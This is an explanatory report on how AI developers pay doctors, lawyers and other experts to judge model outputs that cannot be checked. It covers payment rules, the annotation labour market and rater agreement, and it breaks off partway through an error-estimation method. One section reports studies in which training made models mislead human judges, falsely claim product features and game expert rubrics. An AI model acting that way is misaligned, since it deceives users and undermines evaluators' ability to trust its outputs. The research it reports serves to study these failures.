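# Paying Experts to Supervise AI Where Answers Cannot Be Checked

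## The problem of paying for judgements that nobody can check

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a request, pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to judge what the models write. They use these judgements to train models and to measure how good a finished model is. Some requests, such as those for a computer program, need no human judge because tests can check the result. For advice on a worrying symptom, or on the risk in a contract clause, the company usually has no ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the paid specialists. It therefore has no direct way to tell a careful judgement from a careless one.

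Economists call this problem information elicitation without verification. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 payment rules that theorists have proposed for it. Many come with a proof that people earn more by answering honestly. But according to Lehmann, there is little evidence that the rules make real people more truthful, and what exists is generally weak.

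### How expert judgement gets into a model

In the classic arrangement, an expert reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Records of these choices are called preference data. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works only if the choices carry information about quality, and developers seldom show that they do. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no figure for agreement between the judges.

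Experts also grade single answers, either with a score or by approving or rejecting them. They write reference answers too, which a system can imitate or evaluators can compare with its output. For OpenAI's medical test HealthBench, doctors wrote their own answers and edited the outputs of older models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

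The most ambitious purchase is a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points, for grading an output. HealthBench contains 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote by hand, at a cost that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) calls non-replicable. Rubrics are attractive because an AI grader can apply them to as many answers as the developer likes. But this also means that a careless criterion affects every answer scored with it, whereas a careless comparison spoils only one record. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) warns that the blind spots of a small group of experts can spread this way into the trained model.

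### Four ways for the truth to be out of reach

Sometimes a correct answer exists but is expensive to find. For example, a patent attorney might approve a model's statement that no earlier patent covers an invention. A full search would settle the matter, but it might take days, and the buyer wants thousands of these judgements.

Some judgements can be checked only long after the developer has trained the model and paid the expert. An oncologist, for example, may rate a treatment plan whose merit will show in survival figures ten years later. Promising to pay later helps little, because at a discount rate of 5% a $100 bonus due in thirty years is worth about $23 today. Lehmann adds a worse case, in which the outcome prevents the payment. An analyst might estimate the chance that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter and be paid by that firm after the quarter ends. The analyst can expect to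 be paid only if the firm survives, and so does best to report a risk of zero.

In other cases, competent experts disagree about what the correct answer is. Two psychiatrists may rate a chatbot's reply to a person in distress differently even after reading the whole conversation, because one puts more weight on immediate referral and the other on keeping the person talking. More time and money will not produce a correct answer to check their ratings against.

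Sometimes nobody can ever observe the truth. An economist might judge an AI model's claim that a rent cap reduced building in a city, but nobody can see how much would have been built there without the cap. Lehmann similarly gives policy advice as an example, because the adviser's client sees the results of the decision taken but almost never those of the alternative.

One medical answer can raise all of these difficulties at once, but the buyer has different tools for dealing with them. When the truth is expensive to establish or arrives late, the buyer can still tie some pay to it, by auditing a few items or by using a proper scoring rule (a formula that rewards honest probabilities once the outcome is known). When experts dispute the truth or nobody can observe it, the buyer has little to compare a report with except other people's reports. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules, therefore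 scores each report by its statistical relation to the others.

### From item to payment

The transaction is a chain:

item → effort → signal → report → payment

The expert receives an item, spends some effort on it, and privately reaches a conclusion, called the signal. The expert then sends the buyer a report, which may or may not match the signal, and the buyer pays. The buyer sees the item and the report, but not the effort or the signal.

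*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of the chain. Each item has a hidden quality, high or low. A person who makes full effort bears a cost c and judges the item correctly with some probability p, which is at least one half. A person who makes no effort bears no cost and is right half the time. The person can then report their judgement or anything else.

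Low effort breaks the link between item and signal. Suppose the buyer pays a flat $50 per item and a careful reading costs the doctor $30 worth of time. Careful work leaves her with $20 and careless work with $50. For someone who cares only about money, Lehmann notes, careful work is irrational at any positive cost. To change that, a payment rule has to satisfy

expected pay with effort − expected pay without effort ≥ c.

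The formula leaves out real doctors' professional pride and reputations, so it probably overstates how badly a flat fee performs. It also leaves out that effort comes in degrees. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which models preference annotators, assumes that each further gain in quality takes more effort than the last, so moving from 0.95 to 0.96 takes more effort than an equal gain from a lower starting point.

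When experts misreport strategically, their reports no longer reflect their signals. For example, a specialist who notices a rare drug interaction may keep quiet because the buyer pays for agreement and she expects her colleagues to miss it. An expert may also misreport because she wants the model to learn a particular view. The standard theory mostly rules out this second motive by assuming that experts care about their pay but not about what the buyer does with the information.

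If an expert's pay depends on what colleagues report, the experts can collude by all approving everything, and get paid without reading it. They can do this without talking to each other. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that declaring every item good takes no effort, so a payment rule must pay strictly less for such blanket approval than for honest work.

Experts may also have no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer rating questions without holding any opinion, particularly on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A bonus for honesty cannot elicit an opinion that a person does not have. When people do have an opinion, their report still loses detail, because a doctor who is 55% sure and one who is 95% sure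 both press "approve".

### A worked example: doctors and medical answers

A single invented case makes the payment rules easier to compare. Half of a model's medical answers are sound. A careful doctor approves a sound answer with probability 0.7 and an unsound one with probability 0.2. Multiplying these by one half gives the chance of each combination:

| | Doctor approves | Doctor rejects | Total |
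|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is sound | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Answer is unsound | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The doctor approves 45% of all answers (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45). She is right when she approves a sound answer or rejects an unsound one, so her accuracy is 75% (0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75). About 78% of the answers she approves are sound (0.35/0.45), and about 73% of those she rejects are unsound (0.40/0.55).

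The example also assumes that doctors' errors are independent given soundness, so among unsound answers, one doctor's mistaken approval does not make a second doctor's more likely. Two doctors therefore both approve an unsound answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The independence assumption is optimistic, because doctors who learned from the same textbook will share some mistakes.

A doctor who reads nothing and approves 45% of answers at random has an accuracy of 50%. Her approval rate is the same as the careful doctor's, so a buyer who looks only at approval rates cannot tell the two doctors apart.

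### Honest whatever the others do, or honest if they are

Suppose the buyer later learns the truth about each answer and pays $10 for a correct verdict. A doctor who finds an answer sound expects $7.78 if she approves it and $2.22 if she rejects it. A doctor who finds it unsound expects $2.73 if she approves it and $7.27 if she rejects it. Because her pay does not depend on other doctors' verdicts, honesty is her best choice whatever they do, which makes it a dominant strategy.

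When a buyer cannot check a doctor's verdicts, the buyer can instead pay her $10 whenever her verdict matches a second doctor's. If the second doctor reports honestly, she does best to report honestly too. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither doctor gains by changing strategy alone. But if she expects the second doctor to reject every item unread, she does best to do the same, because she can then count on $10 per item without doing any work. Universal rejection is therefore also an equilibrium, but an uninformative one, because the reports do not depend on the items. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) calls a payment rule "truthful" when honesty is an equilibrium and "dominantly truthful" when honesty maximises expected pay regardless of the others' strategies.

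The gap matters in practice because an equilibrium guarantee depends on what each expert believes about strangers, and the buyer can neither see nor control those beliefs. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a proof that peer-prediction rules always have some uninformative equilibrium, so a designer can at best hope to make it pay less than honesty. Lehmann advises buyers not to use these rules where they can verify the judgements.

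Honest equilibria often also depend on a common prior, the assumption that all participants start from the same beliefs about how items and signals are distributed. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names it as a premise of peer prediction. To see why this matters, suppose one of the doctors believes that only a quarter of the model's answers are sound, and she reads one that looks sound to her. She calculates that it is sound with probability 0.175/0.325, about 54%, so a bonus for correct verdicts would lead her to approve it. But she expects the second doctor to approve it with probability 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 0.2, only about 47%, so if the buyer pays for a match, she rejects an answer that she thinks is probably sound.

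### When the model adapts to the judge

The example has so far treated the model's answers as fixed, but training shifts them towards whatever the judges approve. Suppose the model learns to make its unsound answers more plausible, so that careful doctors approve them with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. The doctors now approve 60% of all answers instead of 45%, although half of the answers are still unsound, and their accuracy has fallen from 75% to 60%.

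*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known attempt to observe this, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using tasks with known correct answers. People then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program. After training, human approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training. Laziness does not explain the increase, since evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

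The training itself had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code. According to their full account on ICLR Blogposts, the software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories at all. When the critics reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model, full stories and other fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared. Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the story mimics a judge with no time to read it. Some judges do work that way, but this is hardly the standard, innocuous training that the original paper claimed to use. The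 critics did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 experiment cannot show how large the effect would be in a sound training run.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in a later experiment, *RLHS*. They trained shopping assistants on approval given straight after the conversation. In simulation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. They then tested trained assistants on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their needs. The approval-trained assistant scored 3.74 out of 5 before and 2.65 after, with a regret rate of 64%. An assistant trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome scored 3.69 and then 3.71, with 23% regret. This evidence is still limited, because the training feedback came from another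 language model standing in for people.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues) examined what the approval-trained models had learned to assert. When one assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, it still made the claim in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. Because these models came from the earlier project, the result explains the shoppers' regret more than it independently confirms it.

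A much larger study of political persuasion did use real human reactions in training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people and used some of the conversations to build a reward model that predicted changes of belief. Using it to choose among candidate replies made open-source models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The drop in accuracy is small, and no developer of a medical assistant would choose persuasion as a target on purpose, but the drop occurred even though nobody asked the models to be less accurate.

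Expert rubrics do not remove the problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training against rubrics lowered the appropriateness of medical answers by 28.9 points, partly because an answer could earn credit by naming a checklist item without analysing it. Writing tasks gained 16.0 points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the quality of the AI grader that applied the rubric. When the grader agreed with a stronger reference panel 76–82% of the time, the training score rose sharply in medicine and science, while the panel's score soon levelled off. A grader with 92% agreement narrowed the gap, but the model still earned credit throughout training that the panel would have refused.

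## The market for expert judgement

About half a dozen AI developers buy expert judgement in bulk, and the firms that supply it compete for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars each. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026) describes this market, drawing on interviews with more than 30 workers and some of their managers. The market arose because models trained on simple grades had become good at sounding smart but remained unreliable, except at programming, where work can be tested automatically. Other professions had no such tests, so developers decided to pay for them and have spent billions of dollars doing so.

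### Buyers, intermediaries and recruits

The best-known supplier is Mercor, a San Francisco company whose three founders started it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with employers. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports a statement by Mercor's co-chief executive, Brendan Foody, that its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. But *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) cautions that Mercor's revenue is gross, and so includes money the company passes on to contractors. Human Resources Director (2026), in *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job*, cites New York Times reporting that in July 2026 Mercor was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total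 of more than $4 million a day. At that rate, contractors would receive about $1.46 billion a year, nearly three quarters of the revenue.

Buyers change suppliers quickly. Scale AI began with ordinary labelling of text and images, then gradually recruited nurses and people with doctorates. Meta invested more than $14 billion in it in 2025, and OpenAI moved its business towards newer suppliers such as Mercor, as Fortune (2025) reported. Mercor lost Meta as a customer after a data breach in spring 2026. Surge AI, which recruits through a platform called Data Annotation Tech, advertises Supreme Court litigators among its experts. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, now sells training data too, and its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in April 2026. Experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers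 $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Suppliers' headcounts can overstate how many experts are working at a given time. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) refers to more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Yet Mercor told Dzieza that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, which is 0.6% of five million. The rest are better understood as a reserve, which costs almost nothing to keep because contractors receive no holiday, health insurance or unemployment benefit, and an AI system conducts the interviews.

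Recruits go through a few checks. One former content marketer, whom Dzieza calls Katya, answered questions about her résumé from an AI interviewer named Melvin. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her work on condition that she sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software. The word "expert" is used loosely. *I Work in Hollywood*, a 2026 WIRED essay by the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, defines an expert as someone who usually has a higher degree, often a master's, and significant work experience. Fowler qualified for both expert projects and basic annotation. Such checks can show that a person is probably able to judge an item well, but not that the person will make the effort.

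### One task from order to delivery

Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry. It asks a supplier for data, and the supplier estimates a price and recruits chemists. A chemist who passes the interview joins a Slack channel where hundreds of others may already be working.

The expert writes a question that someone might ask a chatbot. The client may want only questions that its current model gets wrong, called "stumpers". She then writes the ideal answer, known as a golden output, and a rubric. On some projects she also explains each step of her reasoning in the style of a chatbot's own reasoning. The work can take several hours. Other contractors review the rubric, and still others use it to grade the model's answers.

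Once there is enough material for a batch, the supplier delivers it, and work stops while the developer checks how the data affects the model. If the developer wants more, it may ask for something slightly different. The new instructions often make each task longer, so the supplier's original estimate is too low, and the supplier cuts pay or tells people to work faster. The developer may also decide that it only needs organic chemists, or that it has enough data.

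The developer can learn something about the quality of the experts' work by observing whether the model improved. But that result reflects the whole batch, so the developer cannot use it to tell which of two hundred chemists worked carefully, and it arrives after the supplier has paid them. The only check on an individual task is another contractor's opinion.

Some orders are much larger. In projects that Mercor calls world-building, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants act out a workplace, with their own email accounts and calendars. One team might produce a hundred or more documents for a fictional mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team uses the documents to find tasks that a model fails when working inside the simulated company, then writes golden outputs and rubrics for those tasks.

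The people doing this work know very little about its purpose. Managers refer to the buyer as "the client" and to the project by a codename. Contractors who discover the client's name are not allowed to tell even their colleagues, and under one Mercor agreement they can describe their work only in broad phrases such as improving models for "a top AI lab". On her second project, Katya graded chatbot conversations and had to infer from them that the users were people practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. In a suit filed in December 2025, a worker alleges that he accepted a Mercor project before learning that it required him to record sexually explicit scripts.

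Secrecy protects the client's plans, but it probably lowers the quality of the experts' work somewhat. A physician grading an answer about chest pain would want to know whether the product is for patients or for other physicians, because the best answer depends on the audience.

### Advertised rates and actual earnings

The best public price data come from job advertisements. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects them from the platforms' own job boards and calculates each platform's median. These were the extremes on 4 December 2026:

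| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Pay gaps between platforms arise partly, but not entirely, because they hire in different countries. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In the combined category of law, medicine and finance, it advertised 12.5 times as much, $300 against $24. These categories are broad, and the same one may include both a surgeon and a medical coder. Even so, a spread this wide suggests there is no settled market price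 for an hour of professional judgement.

Newspapers tend to quote the top of the pay range. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that recruiters in October 2026 advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers.

Evidence about what people are actually paid is patchier. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering specialist questions, and OpenAI used the answers. Each question took about two hours, so one answer cost roughly $200 in wages. Dzieza met a playwright making $10,000 a month. A graphic designer whom Dzieza calls Lindsay earned $21 an hour tagging Instagram videos, work that required none of her training.

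EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports that Mercor paid an average of $110 an hour in October but gives no source for the number, so it deserves only moderate trust. Combined with the payroll figures, it allows a rough estimate of how much work people get. Four million dollars a day among 30,000 people is about $133 each, or $930 a week, which is eight or nine hours of work at $110 an hour. Some people work full time and others barely work at all, but the average weekly income is far below the $4,400 that 40 hours at that rate would pay.

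Finding those hours takes a lot of work. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three. Fowler, quoted in Longreads (2026), reports being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Time spent on applications, tests and instructions may also go unpaid. A 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, found that about 34% of their working time was unpaid. Those workers were not doing expert work, but if the same share of a doctor's time were unpaid, an advertised $180 an hour would amount to about $119.

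### What the contract rewards

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor pays its experts by the hour. Hourly pay alone rewards experts for taking longer, even if the extra time doesn't improve their judgement. Suppliers therefore set a target time for each task, which changes the incentive.

Let w be the hourly rate, t the time a task takes and T the target. If the supplier pays nothing beyond the target, the contractor earns

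pay = w × min(t, T).

An expert who is paid only up to a set time per task gains by using all of that time, but any further checking is unpaid. When a task needs longer, her pay therefore gives her no reason to put in the extra effort.

In a lawsuit against Scale AI, a former worker alleges that software allots a set amount of paid time to each task and that any work beyond it is unpaid, according to Gazetteer SF. At Mercor, fear can also lead people to work unpaid. A reality television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris saw colleagues admit on Slack that a tricky task had taken them over the target time, and the next day they were gone. Chris began switching off the clock when time ran out and finishing the work for free.

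Time targets also tend to shrink. One retail expert's target for writing stumpers fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. If a task still took eight hours to do properly, a contractor who did so but billed only the target time would earn 44% of the stated rate. The retail expert instead turned to chatbots for help, which a later section discusses.

Payment per task rewards speed. AFP found a crude example at Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary for ordinary labelling, which paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours. Expert contracts are rarely so crude, but an hourly contract with a tight target also encourages experts to work faster.

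Monitoring software is meant to stop people from billing for idle time. Mercor uses a program called Insightful, which records work to the second and tracks everything a contractor does on the computer. If he has not typed for a few minutes, the program prompts him to confirm that he is still working, and Mercor can deduct time classed as unproductive. This rewards visible activity, which is a poor measure of effort in expert work. A lawyer who rereads a clause and thinks about it may look idle. Chris turned the program off while reading instructions, so it did not record all of his working time.

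Layers of review reward contractors for work that the next contractor will accept. Review can catch careless mistakes and missing criteria. But the reviewer also lacks an answer key and works under time pressure, so an unusual judgement is risky even when it is right. Vague instructions make this worse. Chris's colleagues could lose the project if they handled unclear cases wrongly, but when they asked how to handle them, a manager replied with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment".

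The prospect of more work could in principle motivate contractors to be careful, but only if they know what gets people removed. On Surge AI's platform, workers often receive no notice. They log in to find an empty list of tasks, which they call "the dash of death". One man who trained voice models lost his access this way and never learned whether his quality had slipped or he had worked too much. Such a vague threat encourages workers to keep quiet and stay within the target, because those are the only safe behaviours they can identify.

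Sudden cancellation weakens the motive further. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined and never resumed. On the second, supervisors announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and contractors rushed to claim them before they ran out. Those conditions reward whoever is free and fast. A good reputation would normally carry over to the next employer, but confidentiality agreements stop these workers from proving what they have done. Matthew McMullen, a strategy executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy gives AI developers their pricing power.

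Mercor says project work has always been like this. Its spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that contracts can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The company told Fowler that it tries to give as much notice as possible. A senior employee at another large data company said more frankly that suppliers keep contributors uninformed because clients do the same to suppliers.

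A search of press investigations, accounts of lawsuits, job listings and company statements found no platform that pays its experts by peer prediction. The payment terms on record are hourly rates, target times and fees per task. A platform could be using peer prediction privately, for instance to decide which experts to keep, but there is no public evidence of this.

### Rushed work, credentials and lawsuits

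The clearest documented quality problem is haste. In 2025, raters working on Google's Gemini and AI Overviews through the contractor GlobalLogic told the Guardian that they were rushed, and Human Resources Director repeated their accounts. One had 30 minutes, later cut to 15, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Another, the technical writer Rachael Sawyer, said she was expected to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Academics can face the same pressure. Amanda Brown, an assistant professor of biology who worked through Mercor and Handshake, told The New York Times that her hours increased sharply while deadlines tightened.

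These accounts show that people worked under severe time pressure, but not how many judgements were wrong as a result. Workers with grievances are also more likely to talk to reporters. Still, nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed described the same sequence of rising demands, shorter targets and falling pay.

Pay for the same work can fall abruptly. In November 2025 Mercor ended a Meta project called Musen, citing "project scope changes", and then invited the same people to a similar one, Business Insider reported. The new project, Nova, paid $16 an hour instead of $21, and Lindsay, who was among those invited, found the job exactly the same. Thousands joined anyway. The rate was below California's minimum wage. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit in states with a minimum wage above the project's rate, but that people already on the project could continue. Katya suspected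 that the company was testing how little it could pay without jeopardising the data.

Suppliers cite cheating to defend their surveillance of contractors. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that contractors must install time-tracking software to keep them from cutting corners, and that some had used AI to rate AI outputs. Employees of data companies told Dzieza that they are constantly trying to screen out machine-written submissions.

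There is much less public evidence on false credentials and ordinary spam among experts, too little to estimate how common either is. A video interview and a background check should deter an outright impostor, but they are less useful against a real lawyer who accepts work outside her specialty or stops reading the material after the first week.

Lawsuits over this work have mostly been about pay. In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, the plaintiff alleged that the company promised $25–40 an hour and then reduced or refused payment when a project ran over its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Scale agreed to settle for $12.5 million, which leaves the allegations unproven, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. A worker named Rogowicz sued separately, and Scale told TechCrunch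 that it had paid her fairly and removed her for breaking its community guidelines. The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of the company.

Surge AI has faced a similar proposed class action since May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit*, 2025). Plaintiffs filed three against Mercor in the six months before March 2026. Within weeks of the data breach, they filed at least seven more class actions, over contractors' personal data, according to Bindley (2026) in The Wall Street Journal. Some disputes may now move to arbitration, out of public view. In June a startup that supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked a Texas federal judge to send a misclassification suit to arbitration (Morse, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*, 2026).

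The central legal question is whether these people are independent contractors or employees. The plaintiffs argue that they are employees because the platforms exert "extraordinary control" over them. A platform that tracks every minute to check effort, and dictates the pace of each task, gives plaintiffs better evidence of that control. Employees in California are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and paid rest breaks, so closer monitoring could raise the price buyers pay for every judgement.

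## How far experts agree, and what agreement reveals

When a supplier checks an individual task, it usually asks another contractor. The buyer learns whether the two specialists agree and has to infer from that how good each one is. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can agree by chance or make the same mistake.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Two careful doctors from the running example each approve 70% of sound answers and 20% of unsound ones. They agree on 63% of all answers, both approving 26.5% (0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.2²) and both rejecting 36.5% (0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.8²).

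Now take two doctors who read nothing and each approve 45% of answers at random. They both approve 20.25% (0.45²) and both reject 30.25% (0.55²), so they agree on 50.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the careful doctors, κ = (0.63 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or about 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two doctors are each right three times in four, so a low kappa does not prove that the experts are useless.

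Some ways of reporting agreement hide how much of it could occur by chance. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered 336 multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers, and at least two of them gave the same answer 92% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, that figure would be 100% however the experts answered. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several judges and graded scales, was only 0.34.

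When nearly every item gets the same rating, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can change kappa sharply. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which two annotators scored an AI model's account of the issues in court judgments, calls kappa unstable for this reason and prefers Gwet's AC2 coefficient, which never fell below 0.93. *LP-Eval* (2026) reports 0.94 on the related AC1 for two legal experts grading legal propositions. These coefficients are steadier, but they can be high even when judges don't read the items. Two people who each approve 95% of items at random agree 90.5% of the time, which gives them a kappa of zero and an AC1 of about 0.90. Kappa is therefore more useful to a buyer who suspects that nobody is reading the items.

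### How often specialists agree about AI outputs

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an AI answer met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, two physicians guessing at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore roughly 0.36. HealthBench's own summary reports lower agreement between physicians, from 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives unmet criteria as much weight as the more common met ones.

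HealthBench's successors still use rubrics written by physicians. One successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases, each with its own criteria (*InclusionMed*, 2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports on a Chinese test of the same kind. Two separate groups of physicians graded 5,750 answers, and their agreement was substantial but uneven. The answers that were hard to grade were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care.

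Professionals in other fields do about as well. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI models' work with that of people in 44 occupations, and Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had three graders from the relevant occupation judge each AI output. A comparison took over an hour on average. They scored a win for the model as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and measured the agreement of two graders as

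agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so a tie and a win count as half agreement. The average was 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues give no chance level, but it would be 50% if wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties.

They also found that graders agreed more about weaker models, and they attribute this to the gap in quality being easier to see. Some of the higher agreement is probably due to chance. GPT-4o beat the human professional in only 12.5% of comparisons. If ties were rare, two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 78% of comparisons.

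How far raters agree depends at least as much on the question as on who answers it. *MKA* (2026) applied GDPval's measure to narrow pass-or-fail criteria about facts, numbers and structure, and its three raters agreed 99.8% of the time.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. The scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa was 0.28 because they judged most criticisms correct. For criticisms written by humans, raw agreement was similar (84.7%), but kappa was only 0.12.

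Law and mental health produced some of the lowest scores. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three Thai bar examiners the same 15 essays from a mock examination that law students and AI models had taken. Alpha was 0.36. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the rubric. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies concerning ADHD. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reported higher agreement between two experts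 on 60 emotional-support replies, but kappa still varied from 0.80 for how soothing a reply was to 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user.

| Study | Judges | Question | Raw agreement | Chance level | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians | Does the answer meet this criterion? | 77.5% | about 65% | κ about 0.36 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals, three per output | Is the model's work better than the human's? | 70.8% | about 50% | about 0.42 |
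| Kim and colleagues | 45 scientists | Is this criticism correct? | 85.8% | about 80% | κ 0.28 |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 3 bar examiners | What mark out of ten? | – | – | α 0.36 |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* | 3 psychiatrists | What score from 1 to 5? | – | – | ICC 0.09–0.30 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | 2 experts | How soothing, reframing or endorsing is the reply? | – | – | κ 0.40–0.80 |
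| *MKA* | 3 raters | Does the work pass this narrow criterion? | 99.8% | 57.6% | κ 0.996 |

The values marked "about" follow from the published figures and the kappa formula. The coefficients in the last column differ in detail, so small gaps between rows mean little.

Doctors disagree about patients too, so AI outputs are not uniquely hard to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, but only 48% for borderline abnormalities.

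### Estimating error rates without an answer key

With enough reports, a buyer can do more than count matches. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. They had patient records in mind, but the method works for any set of overlapping judgements. For doctors judging AI answers, it goes as follows:

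1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a provisional truth.
2. For each doctor, calculate how often she approved the provisionally sound answers and how often she approved the unsound ones. Also calculate the share of answers that are sound.
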